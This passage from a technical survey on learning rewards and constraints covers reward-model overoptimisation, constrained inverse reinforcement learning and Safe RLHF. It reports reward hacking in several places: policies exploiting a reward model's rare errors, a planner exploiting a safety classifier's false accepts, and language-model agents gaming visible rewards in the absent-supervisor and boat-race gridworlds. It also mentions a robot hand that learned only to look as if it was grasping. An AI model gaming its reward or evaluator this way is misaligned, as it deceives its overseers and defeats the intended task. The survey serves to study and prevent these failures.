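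The advantage of unlimited comparisons may not hold when actions have uncertain outcomes. Larian and colleagues model a demonstration as a single trajectory that beats the others, which suits environments where each action has only one possible result. In the courier example, an optimal demonstrator who chooses the ramp over the detour shows that the gamble is worth taking, which noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes didn't show.

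They also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity. This happens when the features of trajectories in another environment can differ in ways that they cannot in the first. In the courier's dry yard, for example, no two trajectories differ in their number of wet cells.

The HSCOT algorithm greedily picks environments that together make every available constraint possible, then greedily picks the feedback that supplies those constraints. The tests used two sets of 50 simulated gridworlds, with 10 of each set held out. Rewards learned from HSCOT's choices had zero regret in the held-out worlds of one set and almost none in the other. Choosing the same number of queries at random did worse. In the worlds with lava, random shutdowns were more useful than random comparisons, because people stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, while most pairs of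 trajectories didn't differ in how much lava they touched.

HSCOT assumes a teacher who knows the true weights and can calculate the constraints each answer would imply. It therefore shows how efficient well-chosen feedback could be, but a designer who cannot write down the reward could not run it directly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where to get demonstrations, one environment at a time, from a fixed list of environments with different dynamics. For each environment, the learner estimates how sensitive the best policy is to changes in each direction of the reward weights. Demonstrations there are informative about directions with high sensitivity but provide no information about directions with none. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward,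 then repeatedly picks the environment where demonstrations would be most informative about the directions that are still uncertain.

After the initial cycle, the worst loss across the listed environments is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. For an environment outside the list, the guarantee includes an extra term for reward directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, which shrinks only if the list is changed to reveal more of those directions.

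The experiments used small simulated environments and a demonstrator whose level of randomness the learner knew. In one test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple rotation with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal, and the demonstrator's random wandering there showed that all reachable cells were equally good.

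In another test, the list contained ten sets of dynamics, some similar and some very different. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unfamiliar environments was 0.13 for active choice without the initial cycle, 0.14 for active choice with it, 0.20 for simple rotation and 0.24 for demonstrations in a single environment. When the dynamics on the list all differed by similar amounts, rotation did almost as well as active choice. Villin and colleagues need the initial cycle for their proof, but the version without it did best in both tests.

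## What happens when a learned objective is optimised

A reward model can predict people's judgements accurately and still lead an agent to behave badly. Designers usually check its accuracy on behaviour like that in the training data. Training a policy on the model's scores then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly only because of the model's errors. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how a reward model learns from reference data, while its errors matter most on the behaviour that the optimised policy produces most often.

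### A rare error becomes the best route

Suppose the courier's reward model is learned from 1,000 past trips in the deployment yard. The courier took route D (true return −8) on 500 of them, the longer dry route E (−10) on 499, and the wet route C (−24) on one. The model scores D and E correctly but scores C at −4.

The model is wrong by 20 points on one trip in 1,000, so its average error is 0.02. But a courier that maximises the score takes C every time. The model's average error on the courier's trips is 20, and the courier's regret is 16, the difference between C and D.

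A designer might try to prevent this with the drift penalty used in RLHF. The courier then picks each route with probability proportional to that route's share of past trips multiplied by exp(score/c), where c is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength c | Trips on route C | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trips | 0.1% | −8.99 | −9.01 |
| 2 | 1.1% | −8.49 | −8.70 |
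| 1 | 8.8% | −7.87 | −9.62 |
| 0.5 | 85% | −4.59 | −21.67 |
| 0 | 100% | −4.00 | −24.00 |

The learned return improves with each row of the table. The true return improves at first, because the courier replaces some trips on E with trips on D, then falls sharply as the courier shifts to C.

### When a small training error is enough

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The courier example shows the basic reason. If route C had appeared once in 10,000 trips, the same mistake would have produced an average error of 0.002, but the regret would still be 16. A bad route can be rare enough to keep the average error below any threshold a designer is willing to accept.

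If the training data are fixed and include every route, a small enough error does rule out a bad choice. For C to outscore D, the model must overrate C, underrate D, or both, by at least 16 points in total. The average error is smallest when the whole mistake is on C, which adds 16/1,000 = 0.016, so the courier won't choose C if the average error is below 0.016. The rarer the bad routes are, the smaller the error must be, which makes this condition hard to meet when there are many possible trajectories.

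More generally, let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, π* the best policy under R and π̂ the best under R̂. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under R̂,

regret of π̂ ≤ (average error on π*'s trajectories) + (average error on π̂'s trajectories).

The average error on a policy's trajectories is at most the training error times the largest ratio

(how often the policy produces a trajectory) / (how often it appears in the training data).

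For a courier that always takes C, the ratio is 1,000, so an error of 0.02 becomes an error of 20. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that uses the same two quantities, the error on the training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

The ratio doesn't matter if the error is small everywhere. If R̂ is wrong by at most φ at every possible step, the regret over T steps is at most 2Tφ, whichever states the policy visits. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) makes this assumption, and for runs of H steps its bound on a related risk measure grows by H(H + 1)φ. But a finite set of labels rarely justifies it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the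 true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems persist under regularisation, the general term for penalties like the one in the table. At c = 1, the penalised courier does worse than it did before training. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the learned reward still determines the direction, and a safe value of c depends on an error the designer cannot see.

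### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

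They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by

d = √KL, where KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) over the new policy's answers.

The gold model's score, relative to its starting value, closely followed these curves:

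best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, although its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

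These experiments used the gold model's scores as the ground truth, so they leave out any difference between the labels people give and what those people want.

The pattern doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

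### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL distance, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In their argument, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels provide no information about any others, so even perfect use of the labels cannot beat the best of 2M draws.

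They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the square root.

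According to the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The sensible limit on KL rises by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. A designer who lets the policy move further than this risks optimising the model's errors. However, the theory assumes that the designer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much better a designer could do by using the results of earlier comparisons to choose new ones.

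### Exploiting a safety classifier

A policy can exploit a safety classifier in much the same way. Suppose a yard has 500 unsafe shortcuts, all faster than the best safe route, and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If these errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one shortcut is more than 99%. A planner that picks the fastest accepted route will almost certainly choose an unsafe one, even though the classifier correctly rejects about 99% of the shortcuts. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% still leaves a 39% chance that the planner chooses an unsafe route.

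A random sample of routes would hardly reveal this problem. The planner looks for fast routes because the task reward favours them, so it can choose an unsafe route if the classifier wrongly accepts just one shortcut. A stricter classifier would accept fewer unsafe routes but also reject more safe ones.

Yes-or-no labels don't rank the trajectories that pass, so optimisation favours whichever of them is easiest to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flawed evaluator that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same. If the courier's recipients look only at the top of the box, a classifier trained on their labels may accept a parcel with a soaked base.

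### Labelling the policy's new behaviour

Once the courier starts taking route C, a person can label those trips. The next version of the reward model will give C a lower score, and the courier will switch to D or another overrated route. RLSF and TraCeS correct their classifiers in this way, but TraCeS selects uncertain trajectories to label, so it could miss an exploit that its classifier confidently accepts.

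Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit for language models. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score rises by

βd log k.

Each doubling of the number of stages adds a gain of βd log 2. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions and expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

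Every stage needs new labels. Waiting for bad behaviour is also more acceptable for text that only a labeller sees than for a robot. The labeller can also miss the problem. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Wang and colleagues warn that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, they may end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

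*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses existing comparisons instead, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behaviour. For a courier that always takes C, the single past trip on C would count 1,000 times as much as before. A careless label on that trip could then ruin the model, and if no past trip had used C, there would be nothing to reweight.

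### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

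The courier's learned reward meets both conditions. Its correlation with the true return is about 0.83 over the 1,000 past trips, but the route with the highest learned reward has a true return of −24, compared with an average of −9.01 for past trips.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let m be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is at least

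(1/r) × [m − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average over the new policy's behaviour of

(how often the new policy does this) / (how often the base policy does this) − 1.

The proof splits the proxy into two parts, one proportional to the true reward and one uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The uncorrelated part can account for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy gain, so the rest must come from the true reward.

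For the courier with c = 2, the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.25 points, and the actual improvement is 0.31. With c = 1, the lower bound is −0.65, so the formula does not guarantee an improvement, and the true return falls by 0.61.

The theorem suggests two changes to the usual drift penalty. The first is to replace KL with χ², which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. If the courier always takes C, the KL distance from past trips is 6.9, while the χ² distance is 999. The second is to compare the states and actions that the policies visit instead of their choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

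Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes on four simulated tasks and a language model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The second change makes no difference for a language model that gives single answers.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
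| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. Adding the χ² penalty led to better results than the base policy in all five tasks, although the gain on the pandemic task was small compared with what was possible with the true reward. These results use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't select that strength.

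The guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the base policy, and that the new policy only does things the base policy sometimes does. For behaviour the base policy never shows, the true reward can be anything. The method is therefore most useful when the base policy already behaves well some of the time. For example, if no past trip had used route D, the courier could not safely learn to take it.

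### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another remedy is to trust the learned reward less where it is uncertain. A designer can train several models from different random starting points and lower the reward where their predictions disagree.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines this disagreement with a second measure, the variation between people who score the same step. The method reduces the influence of the reward where either measure is high. In small gridworlds, it reduced reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. Safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the labels. The three annotators were simulated, so the experiment didn't test how well disagreement between real people reveals a faulty reward.

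The method relies on the strong assumption that the gap between the learned and true rewards is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small. Models trained on the same dry yard may all give water a reward near zero, and annotators who don't know that water damages parcels will agree with each other. The penalty is then small even though the models and annotators are all wrong about water.

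### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition but consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. This resembles worst-case planning in inverse reward design, except that a correlation, rather than a posterior, defines the set of possible rewards.

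The worst reward has an explicit formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for it. In the same units as before, the guaranteed improvement is

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

This bound is at least as high as Laidlaw and colleagues' when r is the true correlation. For the courier with c = 2, it raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.31 points, which is exactly the actual improvement. The two match because, with three routes, only two rewards have the required average, spread and correlation, and the true reward is the worse one for this policy.

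The table compares this max-min method with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, in Liu and colleagues' runs of the same tasks. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, and they exclude behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

| Task | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
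| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO on every task, but it earned less true reward on three of the five. An ensemble of reward models, tested only on the language model, reached 16.12, a smaller improvement than either method achieved.

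The method assumes that the true reward is in the set, so the designer needs a reasonable value for r. The results were very sensitive to r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 on the traffic task, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a higher true reward than the reference policy's. They selected r by the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of steps for which someone can supply the true reward.

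A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This excludes many implausible rewards, and on the pandemic task it raised the true reward to −9.9. It also produces the weights of the worst reward, which show the designer which features the policy might be exploiting. The method lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features outside the known set.

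### Language-model agents in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied the optimisation of written proxies in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, including the boat race and the absent supervisor. As in Gallego's experiments, each task has a visible reward and a hidden score. They first tested four models released in 2025 without training them on the tasks. The prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards.

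In the absent-supervisor task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but a hidden score of 13.4. In the boat race, it moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Having to guess the task was part of the problem. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told.

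A high hidden score didn't always reflect safe intentions. In a task where one tile can switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the visible reward with reinforcement learning. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 points of visible reward in the absent-supervisor task and had a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward and had hidden scores near zero.

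These two failures have different causes. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps in the boat race would have earned about 50 points of visible reward, so the agents were not even maximising the proxy. The agents found a rewarding loop early and stopped exploring. In the absent-supervisor task, the visible reward was already close to its estimated maximum of 40, so better optimisation would not have closed the gap.

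Several standard fixes for poor exploration also failed. Giving credit to individual steps and showing the agent more of its own history made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in the absent-supervisor task. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

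## Inferred rewards, inferred constraints and safety classifiers compared

This table compares the methods by what they need and what they produce. An unsafe example is any behaviour that breaks the designer's unwritten rules.

| Method | Evidence | What the designer must already know | Unsafe examples needed? | Output | Can it rank safe options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | The dynamics or a simulator, and how the demonstrator makes mistakes | No, though lapses help to show the size of a penalty | A reward | Yes |
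| Inverse reward design | A proxy reward | The training environment and its dynamics | No | A distribution over rewards | Yes |
| Comparisons | Choices between two behaviours | No reward, dynamics or threshold | Yes, if the model is to score such behaviour correctly | A reward model | Yes |
| Constraint inference | Safe demonstrations | The reward, the dynamics or a simulator, and usually the threshold (often zero) | No | Forbidden states or a cost function | No |
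| Safety classifier | Trajectory labels | Usually the reward, plus a cost threshold (RLSF) or a target acceptance rate (TraCeS) | Yes | A probability that a trajectory is acceptable | No |
| Rules in logic or plain language | Any of the above, or danger warnings | The quantities or concepts that the rules may mention | Depends on the evidence | Readable rules | Only if the rules express preferences |

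Constraints and safety classifiers need a separate reward to rank safe options. An inferred reward can in principle rank safe options and, if its penalties are large enough, rule out unsafe ones. The designer therefore has to decide whether to include safety in the reward or keep it as a separate limit.

### When a limit equals a penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two can produce the same behaviour in a single environment. Take a constrained MDP with reward r, cost c and limit κ. Under two conditions, there is a number λ* ≥ 0 for which the best policy within the limit is also the best policy, with no limit at all, for the reward

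r − λ*c.

The first, Slater's condition, roughly requires that some policy stays strictly within the limit. The second is that the objective includes a strictly convex regularisation term, such as an entropy bonus, which guarantees a single best policy.

Suppose the courier may enter at most 0.5 wet cells per trip on average, and its known reward is −1 per step. With an entropy bonus, it chooses routes by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Without a limit, it would take the wet route C on 98% of trips. C has two wet cells, so the limit allows it on at most 25% of trips. A penalty of 2.55 per wet cell has the same effect. It lowers C's return to −9.10, compared with −8 for the dry route D, so the Boltzmann formula gives C a probability of 0.25.

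Without the entropy bonus, the best policy within the limit still takes C on a quarter of trips, but no penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. The courier always takes C if the penalty is below 2 and always takes D if it is above 2. At exactly 2 the routes are equally good, so always taking C is as good as any mixture.

A complete ban is a special case because no policy can go below its limit of zero wet cells. In this yard, any penalty above 2 makes a courier that always takes the best route choose D, as a ban would. For a Boltzmann-rational courier, no finite penalty is equivalent to a ban. With a penalty of 3, it still takes C on 12% of trips.

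### The same penalty in another yard

λ* depends on the environment because it reflects how much reward the agent gives up to stay within the limit. Suppose a courier that always takes the best route has learned a penalty of 3 per wet cell, enough to make it choose D over C. It then moves to a new yard, where it must choose between a short wet route F and a long dry route G.

| Yard | Route | Steps | Wet cells | Return with a penalty of 3 | True return | Under a ban |
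|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | C | 4 | 2 | −10 | −24 | Forbidden |
| Deployment | D | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | Allowed |
| New | F | 4 | 2 | −10 | −24 | Forbidden |
| New | G | 30 | 0 | −30 | −30 | Allowed |

With the learned penalty, the courier takes F, through the water, while a courier with a ban takes G. F has the higher true reward, −24 compared with −30 for G, so the ban loses the designer 6 points here. The learned penalty leads to the right choice in this case even though it is less than a third of the true penalty.

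The penalty gives the wrong answer if the dry route is shorter. When the dry route has 15 steps, the true reward favours it, but the courier with a penalty of 3 still takes the wet one. The courier makes this mistake whenever the dry route has between 10 and 24 steps. The ban gives the wrong answer only when the dry route has more than 24.

All of this assumes that wet cells carry a penalty, as they do in the courier's true reward. If water were prohibited, perhaps because it carries a chemical that the parcels must never touch, G would be right however long it was. The person who took D in the deployment yard could have had either reason. To find out which, a designer has to ask, or watch what people do when the dry route is very long.

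A large enough penalty can have the same effect as a ban. If crossing water never saves more than 100 steps, a penalty of 101 per wet cell makes the courier avoid water wherever a dry route exists. But demonstrations from an easy yard don't show that the penalty has to be that large.

### Inferring a reward under a known limit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a learner that knows the cost and the limit but not the reward, the reverse of constraint inference. A limit makes the reward harder to identify. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would take it 88% of the time. Ordinary IRL ignores the limit, so it infers from the 75% rate that the actions differ by only 1.10 instead of 2.

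If the limit is later lifted, a learner with this reward will keep choosing the better action 75% of the time. Telling it about the limit only partly helps, because any difference of at least 1.10 would have led to the same behaviour, and the data can't show how much larger than that the true difference might be.

They also prove that a reward is sure to work for all slightly different dynamics and every threshold only if the learner has recovered it up to an added constant. A learner that considers every reward cannot recover it this precisely from one environment with more than one state. A learner that considers a narrower class can, if no nonzero reward in the class is a combination of potential shaping and the safety cost.

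Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid of 36 cells with limits on how often the agent could enter two rectangular zones. The learner was given the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so errors could not come from limited data. The narrow reward class, which allowed rewards only on the 20 boundary cells, met the condition, but the wide class, which allowed a different reward on every cell, did not. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one, with the entropy bonus included.

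| Learner | Class of rewards | Loss with the training limit | Loss with the limit lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limit | Narrow | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the limit | Wide | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limit | Narrow | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limit | Wide | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row could imitate the limit almost perfectly by adjusting individual cells, but it did worst when the limit was removed. Good performance in training was therefore a poor guide to whether the reward would transfer.

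### Ordinary IRL as a way to learn constraints

Constraint inference usually involves three nested problems: finding a cost, finding the multiplier λ that enforces it, and finding a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a separate multiplier is often unnecessary. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may scale its cost function freely, it can learn the product directly as a penalty added to the known reward, which reduces the problem to ordinary IRL.

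They tested this on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five training runs per task. They measured how often a policy broke the constraint and how much reward it earned before its first violation. Even their basic version had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy method for constraint inference, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. The change that helped most was a term that keeps the learned penalty near zero on the demonstrators' own behaviour.

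Earlier IRL methods had performed poorly with unsafe demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues trained on data for the running robot in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories contained a violation. Both their improved IRL method and the maximum-entropy method kept violations near zero. The IRL method earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only when 20% of trajectories contained a violation.

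The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the older method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. The researchers conclude only that IRL can be competitive.

### Whether the learned penalty generalises

These experiments tested each penalty on the task where the robot had learned it. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that a penalty may fail in a different environment. In its example, one route earns 10 and another earns 9, and demonstrators always take the second. A ban on the first route explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5. If the second route earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent that learned the penalty takes the first route, which still earns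 8.5 after the penalty. An agent that learned the ban still avoids it.

Hugessen and colleagues respond that the learned function can serve as a cost in the new environment, with a new multiplier to enforce the limit. But according to the survey, separating the cost from the old multiplier may be no easier than solving the original constrained problem.

This separation is unnecessary for a ban. A total penalty of zero is still zero when multiplied by any number, so a courier with a learned penalty of 3 per wet cell can reject every route with a positive total penalty. In practice the courier would need a small tolerance, because a neural network might assign a penalty of 0.01 to dry cells, and a strict limit of zero would then forbid every route.

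For a limit above zero, the scale matters, but demonstrations can supply it. In the example with a limit of 0.5 wet cells and a penalty of 2.55, the demonstrator's average total penalty is about 1.27. The courier can use 1.27 as its limit in the next yard, which again allows 0.5 wet cells per trip. This works if the limit restricted the demonstrator and the learned penalty is proportional to the true cost.

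Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how much data is needed to learn a separate cost and to learn a reward correction. Their upper bound for the cost is about 1/(1 − γ)² times the bound for the correction, or 100 times when γ = 0.9. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned the demonstrator more reward, since those actions must break the constraint. These are upper bounds, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

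The separate cost transfers better than the reward correction. Yue and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the separate cost preserves a hard constraint in a new environment, while the correction may not. If the limit is above zero, changes in the dynamics can affect both the cost and the correction, but changes in the reward affect only the correction. The guarantee for a hard constraint covers only critical regions that the old and new environments share. Qadri and colleagues showed that the constraint a learner recovers may itself depend on how quickly the demonstrator could stop or turn.

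### When the task reward is also unknown

Both the survey and Hugessen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the task reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reward and the constraint together, using demonstrators with different preferences. If someone who likes grass and someone who likes rocks both avoid water, a shared prohibition is a more natural explanation than two separate dislikes.

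Their algorithm sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups and fits a maximum-entropy reward to each. It then searches for forbidden cells that would make the demonstrations from all the groups more likely. In a 6 × 6 grid with ten trajectories from each of two simulated demonstrators, it correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither demonstrator had visited. The demonstrators' different preferences helped to separate the rewards from the constraint, but they didn't solve the problem of missing data.

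### Separate reward and cost models for language models

A language model's answer can be both helpful and harmful, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

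The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The cost model C learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels, with the loss

−Σ log logistic(C(y_more) − C(y_less)) − Σ log logistic(s(y) C(y)).

The first sum covers pairs in which y_more is the more harmful answer. The second covers individual answers, with the label s = 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point of the cost undetermined. The labels fix it by pushing the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below.

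Dai and colleagues would have liked to require C ≤ 0 for every answer, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They instead maximise the average reward subject to

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit, as in the TraCeS experiments.

Costs here can be negative, unlike in a constrained MDP, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. If d = 0, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9.

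Dai and colleagues took Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. After the third round, human annotators judged 2.45% of answers harmful. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

To test whether the separation mattered, they trained other versions on answers from the first round:

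- **One overall preference.** Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately. The trained model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.
- **A fixed penalty.** The researchers subtracted the cost from the reward with seven different weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.
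- **A classifier as the cost.** Using only a safety classifier's score improved harmlessness much less than the combined cost model did. Dai and colleagues explain that rankings give training a direction in which to improve, while labels help it balance harmlessness against helpfulness.

The result for fixed penalties doesn't necessarily contradict the equivalence between penalties and limits, because the best weight may not have been among those tested. An adjustable multiplier can also help during training, because the policy's average cost changes as it learns.

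*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for relying on direct safety labels because a cost model trained on comparisons must give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and may then treat it as unsafe. The paper shows two harmless answers that Dai and colleagues' model marked as unsafe, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, while the paper's own classifier scored them 0.05 and 0.35. Two examples don't show how common the mistake is. Dai and colleagues also train on labels, which push the costs of both harmless answers below zero even if one cost is higher than the other. Their cost model still misclassified about one answer in seven on test data from all three rounds.

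### Adding a held-out safety test

Safe RLHF aims for an average cost within the limit but doesn't guarantee it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a model to maximise the learned reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a threshold τ.
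3. Generate answers to the prompts in the safety set and use their costs to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The bound on the average cost is

(sample mean) + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The guarantee is that the whole procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ. If the designer sets δ = 0.1, t is about 1.28 for a large sample.

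The guarantee covers the average cost, not each answer. Suppose 95% of 4,000 test answers have a cost of −2 and the other 5% have a cost of 20. The average is −0.9 and the upper bound is about −0.8, so the model passes with τ = 0 even though one answer in 20 is seriously harmful.

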